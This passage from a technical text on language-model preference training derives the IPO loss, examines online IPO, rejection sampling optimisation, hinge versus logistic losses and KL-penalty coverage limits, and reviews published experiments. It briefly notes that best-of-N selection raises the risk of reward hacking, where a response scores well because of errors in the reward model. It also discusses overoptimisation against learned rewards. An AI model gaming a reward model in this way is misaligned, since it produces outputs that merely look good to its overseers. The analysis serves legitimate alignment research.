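E[ ( h(y, y′) − I/β )² ].

The substitution looks wrong, since for any particular pair the average of I is p(y ≻ y′) and not u(y) − u(y′). Over all pairs, however, the two losses differ only by a constant. Expanding the squares shows that π and the preferences meet only in the cross terms. For the labels, the cross term is

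E[ h(y, y′) I ] = E[ a(y) u(y) ] − E[ a(y′) (1 − u(y′)) ] = E[ a(y) (2u(y) − 1) ],

because y wins a share u(y) of its comparisons and a response in the position of y′ loses a share 1 − u(y′). For the original loss, the cross term is 2E[ a(y) u(y) ] − 2E[ a(y) ] E[ u(y) ]. Two independent draws from the same distribution each win half the time on average, so E[ u(y) ] = 1/2 and the two expressions agree.

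Each judgement can enter this loss twice, once as a win for y_w with label 1 and once as a loss for y_l with label 0. Averaging the two terms gives

½( h − 1/β )² + ½h² = ( h − 1/(2β) )² + constant, where h = h(y_w, y_l).

The IPO loss is therefore

L(π) = E[ ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )² ].

Training moves the margin of each recorded winner over its loser towards 1/(2β), which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) uses the same target in its common notation for these losses. Raheja and Pochhi's version has a target of 1/β, so their β must be twice as large to give the same policy.

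When judges disagree about a pair of responses, their labels push the pair's margin in opposite directions. If a share p of them prefers y, and training can set this pair's margin freely, the margin settles at (2p − 1)/(2β). With a 73% preference and β = 0.1, IPO's margin is 2.3, while DPO's would be 10.

The proof requires both responses to be independent draws from μ. A dataset that pairs the best of several responses with the worst breaks this condition. IPO then fits the margins (2p − 1)/(2β) by least squares, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. The resulting optimum need not be the tilted policy for any average win rate.

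### Why other choices of Ψ lack such a loss

Suppose a developer wants to use some other Ψ. The loss would need a quantity, computed from a single label, whose average is Ψ(p). Any function f of the label has the average

p f(1) + (1 − p) f(0),

which is a straight line in p. One yes-or-no judgement can therefore give an unbiased estimate of Ψ(p) only when Ψ is affine, meaning that it has the form cq + d. Every affine choice with positive c is IPO with a rescaled β, so the family yields no further method this way.

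Collecting more labels per pair helps only a little. Estimating p² without bias takes two independent labels for the same pair, and k labels allow unbiased estimates of polynomials in p up to degree k. The logit is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of labels is enough to estimate it without bias. DPO avoids this problem by assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

### What the squared loss changes in training

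DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the pair's margin grows, but never reaches zero. The gradient of IPO's loss with respect to the margin is proportional to the difference between the current margin and a target of 1/(2β). It is zero at the target and changes sign above it, so IPO lowers margins that exceed the target.

On pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the preference label, however, IPO's squared loss increases the update more than DPO does. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has fallen to −20 gets about 1.8 times its starting weight under DPO and 5 times under IPO. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, warn that DPO's focus on such pairs hurts when the label is wrong, and IPO's larger increase makes this worse. IPO's bounded score therefore limits the final policy but doesn't make individual updates robust to bad labels.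 Houliston and colleagues propose reducing DPO's updates when estimated preference uncertainty is high, and extend the idea to IPO.

A fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference policy's preference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if π_ref favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2β) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss on that pair still favours it. At β = 0.1, this threshold corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so two long responses can easily differ by more. As with DPO, a low loss is therefore weak evidence of which response the model will produce.

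### Two worked examples

Suppose there are two possible responses, a judge always prefers the first, and μ and π_ref are uniform. Because a response ties with itself, the first has an average win rate of 0.75 and the second 0.25. IPO gives the first response probability σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 at β = 1, 0.993 at β = 0.1, and approaches the reference value of 0.5 as β grows. DPO gives it probability 1 at every β.

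In the three-response medical example with μ = π_ref, the average win rates are 0.645 for the risky answer A, 0.431 for the careful answer B and 0.240 for the refusal C. Tilting by these instead of by the rewards gives much milder policies:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from π_ref, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| IPO, β = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
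| DPO, β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | above 0.9999 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.69 |

IPO at β = 0.25 gives results close to DPO at β = 1 because the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its midpoint, so for nearly even pairs a difference in win rate is about a quarter of the difference in reward. Comparing IPO and DPO at the same β therefore mostly compares a strong penalty with a weak one. A fair comparison requires tuning β separately for each method or comparing them at equal KL.

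### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on bandit problems with a few actions and no prompts. They gave each policy one adjustable logit per action, used a uniform reference policy, and trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds.

The first dataset held three judgements: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO put all its probability on a for every β tested. IPO stayed near the reference when β was large. IPO's exact optimum gives (a, b, c) probabilities of (0.45, 0.32, 0.23) at β = 1 and (0.96, 0.03, 0.001) at β = 0.1.

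The second experiment concerned an action, c, that never wins. Such actions are common when the number of possible responses is huge and the dataset is small, since many responses will appear once and lose. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives c's probability to zero at every β, while under IPO it falls gradually as the penalty weakens. The dataset printed in the paper can't produce this result, because it contains only one win each for a and b and never compares c with either, so neither training loss would change c's logit. Adding one comparison in which c loses to b reproduces the reported behaviour. DPO's training loss then keeps falling as c's probability approaches zero, while IPO gives c a probability of 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1.

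A third test used four actions with partly cyclic preferences. Action 4 beat each of the others 75% of the time. Action 1 beat action 2 99% of the time but lost to actions 3 and 4. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured action 4 and DPO favoured action 1. Azar and colleagues attribute the difference to the 99% result, but that explanation is incomplete. With equal numbers of each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks actions by their total wins. Action 4 has the most, so DPO's population optimum also favours it. Uneven sampling of pairs or incomplete convergence probably contributed.

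These experiments confirm the overfitting argument in the setting where it holds exactly. The paper leaves language models to future work.

### How the comparison distribution shapes the result

DPO's optimum does not depend on μ if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and coverage is full, but IPO's always does, because u is a win rate against μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this dependence for a known table of preferences.

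Consider three responses, D, E and F. Judges prefer D to each of the others 55% of the time, and prefer E to F 95% of the time. D beats every rival, but with uniform μ its average win rate is 0.53 and E's is 0.63, so IPO moves more probability to E. If nearly all the compared responses are D, the average win rates become 0.50 for D and 0.45 for E, and D ranks first. Chen and colleagues prove that no μ fixed in advance avoids such failures for every set of preferences. For any preferences with an overall winner, some μ ranks it first, typically one that favours the better responses, but finding that μ requires knowing the preferences. For some consistent rankings, no μ reproduces the full order.

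Changing μ cannot change the order of the responses if preferences satisfy strong transitivity. This means that if the ranking is A, B, C, judges prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition, but μ still changes how strongly IPO separates the responses. In the medical example at β = 0.1, IPO's odds of A against B are about 7 to 1 if nearly all the compared responses are refusals, and about 17 to 1 if nearly all are A. Chen and colleagues prove a general version for Bradley–Terry preferences in which a few good responses are much better than a large number of bad ones. In that case, shifting μ towards the better responses widens the gaps among the good ones.

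So the developer's choice of dataset is part of IPO's objective. A developer who uses IPO as one step in a constrained pipeline has to account for μ as well as β and π_ref.

### When the policy is its own opponent

A developer can also replace the fixed μ with the policy being trained. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, call this online IPO. At each step the current policy writes two responses, a trained preference model estimates which is better, and the IPO loss updates the policy. The gradient doesn't flow through the sampling step. Training is stationary when

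π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π)/β ),

where p(y ≻ π) is the average win rate of y against the policy's own responses. Since π appears on both sides, this is a fixed-point condition and no longer a formula for the answer.

The condition describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Each of the game's two players chooses a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers their response, minus β times their policy's KL divergence from π_ref, plus β times their opponent's. Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's expected gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play in this game, where one policy is improved against a copy of itself. This links IPO to Nash learning from human feedback, a method for finding such an equilibrium without a reward function.

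The choice of opponent can matter a lot when preferences are cyclic. In the earlier 60% cycle, with a uniform reference and β = 0.05, nearly all the compared responses might be B. Offline IPO then gives A 87% of the probability because A usually beats B, even though judges prefer C to A 60% of the time. The equilibrium gives each response a third. Under Bradley–Terry, the effect can be much smaller. In the medical example at β = 0.1, moving from μ = π_ref to online IPO raises A's probability only from 92.9% to 93.6%.

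Online DPO doesn't have this property. Calandriello and colleagues show that under Bradley–Terry the RLHF optimum remains a stationary point of online DPO, as it is of offline DPO. With only two responses, online DPO and online IPO share a stationary point only if judges are evenly split between them.

IPO-MD is intermediate between offline and online IPO, and draws both responses from a geometric mixture of the current policy and π_ref. If m is the weight on π_ref, the mixture at the fixed point is the Nash equilibrium of the same game with the penalty weight increased from β to β/(1 − m). Sampling whole responses from this mixture isn't feasible, so the implementation approximates it by mixing the two models' logits one token at a time. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) builds on IPO-MD for safety training and cites the bounded score as an advantage over DPO.

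Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Chen and colleagues analyse a pipeline that solves the IPO problem completely in each round, then uses the new policy to generate the next round's comparisons. With the 60% cycle, a fixed uniform reference and all responses drawn from the latest policy, the equilibrium is unstable whenever β is below about 0.058. The policy moves to A, then to C, which beats A, then to B, and never settles. For a 90% cycle the threshold rises to 0.23. Letting the reference follow the policy worsens the instability, and if the reference is always the previous round's policy, the equilibrium is unstable at every β. Drawing some comparisons from a fixed source, raising β or anchoring the reference improves stability, and sufficiently strong settings guarantee convergence.

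If preferences are strongly transitive and the reference follows the policy completely, the policy gradually puts all its probability on the top response instead of oscillating. A fixed reference prevents total collapse. Chen and colleagues simulated these dynamics on four-response preference tables built from human ratings in HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. Stronger feedback increased oscillation in the 118 cyclic tables and concentration in the 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They did not train a language model, and they picked a rating attribute at random for each pair of responses, which can create cycles that no judge would express.

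### IPO against DPO on language models

Calandriello and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, on summarisation. They used a policy with 770 million parameters and a preference model with 3 billion, and evaluated the results with PaLM 2, a larger Google model. They trained online with every method. For IPO and DPO, they tried five values of β each, then did three training runs at each method's best value.

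| Winning method | Opponent | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | Online DPO | 60.8% |
| Online IPO | Regularised policy gradient | 79.1% |
| Online IPO | IPO-MD | 51.5% |
| Online DPO | Regularised policy gradient | 72.7% |

The difference between online IPO and IPO-MD was within the variation between runs. IPO's lead over DPO was larger than that variation, but the overfitting argument doesn't explain it, because the preference model gave a probability for each pair instead of a yes or no. The apparent certainty that makes DPO's penalty ineffective should therefore rarely have arisen.

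In the same experiment, the two methods performed similarly at small β, but IPO's score fell much faster as β grew, so DPO better tolerated a β that was set too high. The best β was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, close to the factor of four expected from the slope of the logistic curve. Both methods did much better online than offline, although Calandriello and colleagues point out that their starting model already wrote good summaries, which strongly favoured online training.

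Evidence for the offline loss is weaker. *ConfPO* (2025), a paper on training only the most informative tokens, lists IPO among many DPO variants that show no consistent advantage over standard DPO. It contrasts them with SimPO, which drops the reference policy and did better on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard chat benchmarks. Researchers still use IPO as a baseline that doesn't assume Bradley–Terry, for example in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026). Early stopping and shared parameters may explain the gap between the bandit results and the benchmarks, if they already prevent most of the overfitting that IPO was designed to remove.

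## Rejection sampling optimisation (RSO)

IPO's optimum depends on the comparison distribution μ. The source of the pairs can also matter for DPO when data are limited, even though DPO's optimum does not depend on μ if judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and the pairs cover every response. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. RSO trains the policy on pairs drawn from an estimate of the tilted policy, and uses a separate ranking model to select and label the responses. It therefore needs the reward model that DPO removed, but it still trains the policy offline with a simple loss on pairs.

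### The objection to DPO's data

Liu and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood estimation of the optimal policy requires pairs sampled from that policy, but DPO uses pairs sampled from other policies.

This claim is too strong as a statement about maximum likelihood. DPO models the chance that one response beats another given both, and that estimate is valid however the pair was chosen. Liu and colleagues themselves note that the preference formula doesn't depend on the distribution of the responses. A better argument is that the estimate may be less accurate, because a finite dataset from other models may contain few responses like those the trained policy will write, and a network with limited capacity best fits the responses it sees most often.

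Such mismatches are common. According to *DCRM* (2025), a paper on measuring the quality of response pairs, earlier DPO datasets often paired the outputs of two different people or models without regard to the reference policy. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) compared responses on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and found that every starting model tested tended to assign higher probability to its own responses than to the dataset's.

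Sampling from the target policy also has a drawback. In the medical example at β = 1, the refusal C appears in 36% of pairs drawn from π_ref but only 8% of pairs drawn from the tilted policy. Pairs from the tilted policy therefore provide more information about the common responses and less about how rare refusals should be.

### From a ranking model to sampled pairs

RSO begins by training a ranking model, ρ, on human comparisons. The model takes a prompt and two responses labelled A and B, then outputs the letter of the better one. Its probability of outputting "A" is the estimated preference for A. Randomly swapping the two responses stops the model from favouring one position. On held-out human comparisons, the ranking model was right 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for dialogue.

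The sampler needs a score for each response, so RSO compares every candidate with a baseline response y_b, a random output of the reference policy:

r(x, y) = log( ρ(x, y, y_b) / (1 − ρ(x, y, y_b)) ).

Under Bradley–Terry, this equals the reward of y minus the reward of y_b. The choice of baseline then doesn't matter, because it shifts every score by the same amount. With cyclic preferences, the baseline can change which response scores highest. In the earlier 60% cycle, A scores highest with baseline B, B with baseline C, and C with baseline A.

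Next, RSO draws candidates from the reference policy and accepts or rejects each one at random. Rejection sampling in general needs a constant M large enough that Mπ_ref(y) is at least π*(y) for every response. It then accepts y with probability π*(y)/(Mπ_ref(y)). For the tilted policy, π*(y)/π_ref(y) equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so the smallest valid M is exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward. The unknown Z cancels and leaves

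probability of accepting y = exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β ).

The chance of drawing and accepting y is π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which is proportional to the tilted policy. The accepted responses therefore follow that policy. The medical example at β = 1 gives these figures:

| Response | π_ref | Chance of acceptance | Drawn and accepted | Share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full but risky | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.784 |
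| B, careful | 0.3 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.173 |
| C, refusal | 0.2 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.042 |

The fourth column sums to 0.64, the acceptance rate in the first round.

In practice r_max is unknown, so RSO draws 64 candidates and uses the highest reward among them. It goes through the candidates repeatedly until it has accepted eight. After each pass it removes the accepted responses and recalculates r_max from the rest, so the best remaining candidate is certain to be accepted on the next pass, unless RSO accepts its eighth response before reaching it. This keeps the sampler efficient but changes the distribution. For example, once A is removed, B's chance of acceptance rises from 0.37 to 1.

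Liu and colleagues prove that the accepted responses come from the tilted policy in the limit of infinitely many candidates. Choosing 8 of 64 candidates makes a response, on average, at most eight times as common among the accepted responses as among the candidates. The distribution of accepted responses is therefore within log 8 (about 2.1 nats) of the candidate distribution, however small β is. The candidates also aren't exact samples from π_ref, because Liu and colleagues drew them at temperature 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, which favours the model's more probable responses.

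Finally, RSO groups the eight responses into four pairs, uses the ranking model to label the preferred response in each, and trains the policy on these pairs.

### How this differs from best-of-N

Many papers use "rejection sampling" for a simpler procedure, also called best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses the term this way and notes that a larger N increases the risk of reward hacking, where a response scores well because of errors in the reward model.

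As β approaches zero, RSO's sampler becomes best-of-N because it can accept only the highest-reward candidate. Repeating the rounds then selects the top eight of the 64 candidates. As β grows, the sampler accepts nearly every candidate and returns ordinary samples from the reference policy.

At a fixed β, true rejection sampling has the same target distribution regardless of the number of candidates, while best-of-N moves further from the reference as that number grows. In the medical example, best-of-N selects the risky answer 75% of the time with two candidates, 94% with four and almost always with 64. Rejection sampling at β = 1 selects it 78% of the time however many candidates are available.

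### Logistic and hinge losses

RSO's choice of pairs is separate from its choice of loss. Liu and colleagues tested DPO's logistic loss and two versions of the hinge loss, which stops penalising a pair once its margin is large enough.

The hinge loss came from sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), a method that Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, adapted to human preferences. SLiC minimises

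max( 0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) ) − α log π(y_target|x),

where δ is the required margin and α weights a second term that keeps a good target text likely. The first term contains no reference policy, so it pushes the log-odds of the winner over the loser up to δ, wherever they started. Liu and colleagues' modified version, hinge-norm, replaces each log-probability with a log-ratio. It moves the log-odds by a fixed amount relative to π_ref.

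Write h for the margin in log-ratio between y and y′, p for the probability that a judge prefers y, and γ for the scale that multiplies the margin inside the loss. The expected logistic loss on this pair is

−p log σ(γh) − (1 − p) log σ(−γh).

Its derivative is γ(σ(γh) − p), which is zero when σ(γh) = p. The optimum is therefore

h = (1/γ) log( p/(1 − p) ).

The expected hinge-norm loss is

p max(0, 1 − γh) + (1 − p) max(0, 1 + γh).

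Suppose p is between 0.5 and 1. As the margin h grows, the loss falls with slope 1 − 2p in γh while γh is between −1 and 1, then rises with slope 1 − p once γh exceeds 1. The optimum is therefore h = 1/γ for every such p.

| Preference for y | Logistic, γ = 1 | Hinge-norm, γ = 1 | Logistic, γ = 0.05 | Hinge-norm, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1 | 43.9 | 20 |

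Training with the hinge loss recovers which response is better but not the size of the reward gap. With several responses, the pairs also constrain one another. In the medical example at γ = 1, with equal numbers of each pair, the hinge-norm optimum happens to match the logistic one because neighbouring rewards differ by exactly 1. If B's reward were 1.5 instead of 1, the logistic loss would separate A from B by 0.5 and B from C by 1.5, while hinge-norm would still separate both pairs by 1.

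### What sets the distance from the reference

DPO uses the same β in its derivation and its loss, whereas RSO has separate settings for the sampler (β, 0.5 by default) and the loss (γ, 0.05 by default). These two defaults imply very different policies.

If preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the pairs cover every response, and the labels occur at the true preference rates, the logistic loss has the same population optimum for any source of pairs. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(r/γ), so γ sets its distance from the reference, and β affects only which comparisons the policy is trained on. With the defaults, the sampler's target is π_ref tilted by exp(2r), while the policy that minimises the loss is π_ref tilted by exp(20r). In the medical example, the risky answer has 92% of the probability under the sampler's target and virtually all of it under the optimal policy.

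The sampler's β can still influence the trained policy when data are limited, the network is restricted or training stops early. But it is not the weight of a KL penalty on that policy, and raising it does not guarantee a smaller KL divergence.

Liu and colleagues do not specify whether each label is the ranking model's more likely answer or a random draw from its probabilities, though their description of a model that outputs A or B suggests the former. Such hard labels make a 51% preference look as certain as a 99% one, so the logistic loss has no finite optimum, as with unanimous judges. Neither γ nor β then fixes the final distance from the reference, which depends much more on the length of training. Hinge-norm is less affected because its loss reaches zero at a margin of 1/γ. Drawing labels at random from the ranking model's probabilities would preserve the strength of each preference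 on average but make the data noisier.

In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation policies with logistic, squared, hinge and other losses for up to 20,000 steps and judged them with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The losses gave similar trade-offs between KL and quality, and performed best at similar KLs. For a given loss, both its scale and the number of training steps affected the KL, so a developer could often reach the same KL by changing either.

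### The original experiments

Liu and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three losses (logistic, SLiC's hinge and hinge-norm) and three sources of pairs. The "direct" source was the original human comparisons. For "reference samples", they drew eight responses from the supervised model, and for "RSO samples", they used rejection sampling to reduce 64 candidates to eight. The ranking model labelled the pairs from the last two sources.

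The policy was T5-large (770 million parameters) and the ranking model was T5-XXL (11 billion). The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful answers in Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows how often Google's PaLM 2-L preferred the policy's output to the target text from supervised training.

| Task and loss | Direct | Reference samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, logistic | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
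| Reddit, hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| Reddit, hinge-norm | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| Dialogue, logistic | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| Dialogue, hinge | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| Dialogue, hinge-norm | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |

RSO samples gave the best result in every row. On dialogue, though, most of the improvement came from switching to reference samples, which raised the logistic result by 15.6 points. Rejection sampling added only 1.4 more. The switch to reference samples also replaced human labels with those of a much larger ranking model and used prompts from the supervised training set, so the 15.6-point gain can't be attributed to the source of the responses alone. The comparison between reference samples and RSO samples has fewer confounds and favours RSO by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

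Some of that gain may come from looking at more candidates. When Liu and colleagues used all 64 reference samples in a knockout tournament, the policy won 71.1% of comparisons on Reddit, close to RSO's 71.9%. Their two tables report 69.0% and 68.5% for what appears to be the same reference-sample setting, so a difference of less than one point is weak evidence that one method is better.

Human raters compared the three sources side by side. With the logistic loss, they chose the RSO response as best for 48% of Reddit posts, the direct one for 21% and the reference-sample one for 10%. On dialogue, the shares were 31%, 15% and 22%. On Reddit, PaLM 2-L had instead rated reference samples above direct training.

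With a T5-XXL policy, RSO's advantage over DPO shrank to one percentage point on Reddit (86.0% against 85.0%) but remained large on dialogue (70.3% against 52.8%). In a test of transfer to news articles, the policy trained with RSO's logistic loss won 39.7% of comparisons and the DPO policy won 37.4%.

The default scales, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, did best in tests on Reddit. With β fixed at its default, γ = 0.05 did better than 0.005 or 0.5. With γ fixed at its default, β = 0.5 did better than 0, 0.05 or 5. These comparisons used the win rate according to the ranking model, which had also selected the training pairs and was used to choose the best checkpoint of each run. A separate "gold" reward model provided another check, but it had learned from the same human comparisons and could share their biases. The results for the original hinge loss illustrate this risk, since on Reddit samples from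 RSO it scored higher than the other losses with both reward models but lower with PaLM 2-L.

Sampling and ranking took less than 10% of total training time. Liu and colleagues did not compare RSO with PPO, so the experiments don't show how much of online reinforcement learning's advantage RSO recovers.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit from training on a model's own responses. When they trained SLiC directly on other models' summaries, the outputs kept getting longer, but training on the model's own ranked samples converged. With the best checkpoint chosen for each, the ranking model scored summaries from the directly trained model above the reference summaries 82.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the model trained on its own samples. Raters also preferred this second model's summaries to those from a 6-billion-parameter PPO model 66% of the time, but its summaries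 were longer, and the two models did about equally well at matched lengths.

### Sampling from the current policy

RSO collects its pairs once, before policy training, whereas on-policy methods collect new pairs from the current policy after each round. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason why on-policy collection can need much less data. As the policy improves, it produces more of the responses that distinguish the target from nearby policies, so later batches are more informative.

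The theory assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and policies whose log-ratios are linear in a fixed set of features. Let C measure how poorly the reference covers the target, R how far the target may lie from the reference, and ε the permitted error. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, offline learning needs about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, these formulas give 10 million comparisons for offline learning and 250,000 for on-policy DPO. On-policy training still needs a first batch large enough to compensate for poor coverage.

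Kim and colleagues then tested DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Three passes over fixed pairs raised this to 41.3%. Three successive on-policy rounds gave 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%, so on-policy training did better only from the second round, after the pairs had been refreshed. In a smaller summarisation test, the model stopped improving after one offline pass over the first round's pairs but kept improving with on-policy training.

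The result supports RSO's premise that it matters where pairs come from, but not the stronger claim that they should all come from the target. Kim and colleagues also analyse a sampler that takes half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover every feature. In theory, this sampler reaches the target in two rounds regardless of how well the reference covers the target. They did not test this mixture on language models.

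Tang and colleagues' analysis of general losses suggests another benefit of fresh samples. Near the reference, an offline loss acts like a squared penalty on the margins of the pairs in the dataset. If both responses come from the current policy, the penalty's gradient points in the same direction as that of the reverse KL. If the pairs come from another distribution, the loss can fall while the KL rises.

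Fresh responses still need labels. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a cheaper compromise in which developers generate one batch from the model before training and mix it with existing comparisons. *Ada-RS* (2026), a method for teaching models when to reason before answering, still uses rejection sampling. It draws equal numbers of responses with and without reasoning, accepts pairs with a probability based on their rewards, and then trains with DPO and an added likelihood term.

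Soft probability labels preserve information that hard labels discard, but they produced no clear gain when Kim and colleagues tested them in DPO. Their version weights both possible outcomes by the reward model's preference probabilities. After three on-policy rounds, it had a length-adjusted win rate of 44.0%, against 45.4% for ordinary DPO. Without the length adjustment, the rates were 44.1% and 43.5%.

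Repeated rounds all have the same target if π_ref stays fixed, but the tilts multiply if each round uses the previous policy as its reference. K rounds with the same reward then give a policy proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/β). In the medical example, two such rounds at β = 1 raise the probability of the risky answer from 78% to 92%, the same as one round at β = 0.5. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of this compounding problem in REBEL, a method that fits margins directly to reward differences and resets the reference each round. REBEL's length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracted part of the reward already built into the policy reached 44.1% in the fifth round.

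## What the penalty does when data are limited

DPO and RLHF have the same optimum only if, among other conditions, the data are unlimited and the pairs cover every response. A real dataset compares only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. Neither DPO nor IPO directly limits the probability of responses missing from the data, whatever the value of β.

### How the winner can lose probability

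In the medical example, suppose the dataset compares only the careful answer B with the refusal C, and judges prefer B 73% of the time. If each response had its own logit, training would raise B's, lower C's and leave A's unchanged. But a neural network shares parameters between responses, so changing one response's logit also changes others. As a crude model, suppose the network represents only how detailed a response is, with scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Training can then only multiply each reference probability by exp(s × detail) and renormalise. At β = 1, the margin of B over C is s, and the average DPO loss is lowest at s = 1.

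| Response | π_ref | After DPO on B against C |
|---|---|---|
| A, full but risky | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| B, careful | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| C, refusal | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.582, the lowest value any policy can reach on these data. Meanwhile, the preferred response loses almost half its probability and the rejected one loses most of its own. All of the lost probability goes to A, which appears in no pair, in an effect called likelihood displacement.

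Whether it does harm depends on how judges would rate the risky answer, which the dataset doesn't record. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, as before, this policy is exactly the RLHF optimum, and the network has extrapolated correctly. If the risky answer's reward were −3 instead, the dataset and the resulting policy would be the same. Either way, average safety drops from −0.15 to −0.66.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use features of this kind to argue that falling likelihoods can be a good sign. When the dataset contains only mediocre responses, a policy has to move probability away from both responses in a pair to reach a better one outside the data. Their argument requires shared features that correctly relate the unseen response to the seen ones. They show that without such features, DPO can mistakenly raise the likelihood of worse responses. *Preference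 Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* raises the concern that the lost probability may be going to undesirable text outside the data. The two views are compatible, because the same training step can extrapolate correctly on one prompt and wrongly on another. Razin and colleagues (2024) also analysed the decline, as Zhang and Ranganath (2025) note in *Preference learning made easy*.

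### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the dataset represents the responses that a policy would give. When the compared responses come from π_ref, Song and colleagues define coverage using the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Global coverage means that this ratio is at most some constant C for every response and every policy. If a policy can be any distribution over responses, one policy always gives the response that is least likely under π_ref, so C must be at least 1 divided by that response's probability under π_ref. There are about 10^113 possible strings for the 24-token continuations that Ziegler and colleagues used, so C would be at least about 10^113.

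The constant C matters because training controls errors on the dataset's responses, while the policy's quality depends on the responses it generates. If a response becomes C times as common after training, an error on it counts up to C times as much. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most of order C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward under π_ref. With C at 10^113, this bound is too large to give a useful guarantee.

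Song and colleagues also prove that DPO has no guarantee when global coverage fails. Their counterexample has three responses, and π_ref gives the third zero probability. If DPO's implicit rewards for the first two are both too low by 0.01, the errors cancel in the margin and the loss is still at its minimum. At β = 0.1, however, an error of 0.01 lowers the log-ratio by 0.1, so the first two responses together keep only exp(−0.1), or 90.5%, of the probability. The other 9.5% goes to the third response, which makes the policy's reverse KL from π_ref infinite and the penalised objective minus infinity. They construct a similar failure for IPO.

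The penalty is infinite only if π_ref gives the third response a probability of exactly zero, which neural language models seldom do. If π_ref gives that response one time in ten billion, the leak incurs a penalty of only about 0.2 at β = 0.1. This case is more worrying for anyone relying on the penalty, because the damage then depends mostly on how bad the third response is.

Online RLHF needs less coverage than DPO because it measures the KL on responses the policy itself generates. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, Song and colleagues show that the trained policy's KL is at most 2R/β. It is then enough to assume local coverage, a weaker condition that bounds the ratio only for policies within that distance. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's scores, but DPO's reward is β times a log-ratio, and nothing in its loss caps that for responses outside the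 dataset. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF would fail in the same way with an unbounded reward model, so the separation they prove depends partly on bounding the reward.

Local coverage can still be poor. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound on the KL is 20 nats. Even a policy within 2 nats of π_ref can give, 10% of the time, a response that π_ref gives about once in five billion samples, which is a probability ratio of about 485 million.

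### Is the KL penalty too weak?

The reverse KL tolerates such a policy because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this makes the penalty too weak to prevent overoptimisation against a learned reward. They conclude that offline overoptimisation is avoidable, because it happens when existing algorithms use the data badly, not because the data lack the necessary information.

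They measure coverage by the average ratio under the policy,

C(π) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π.

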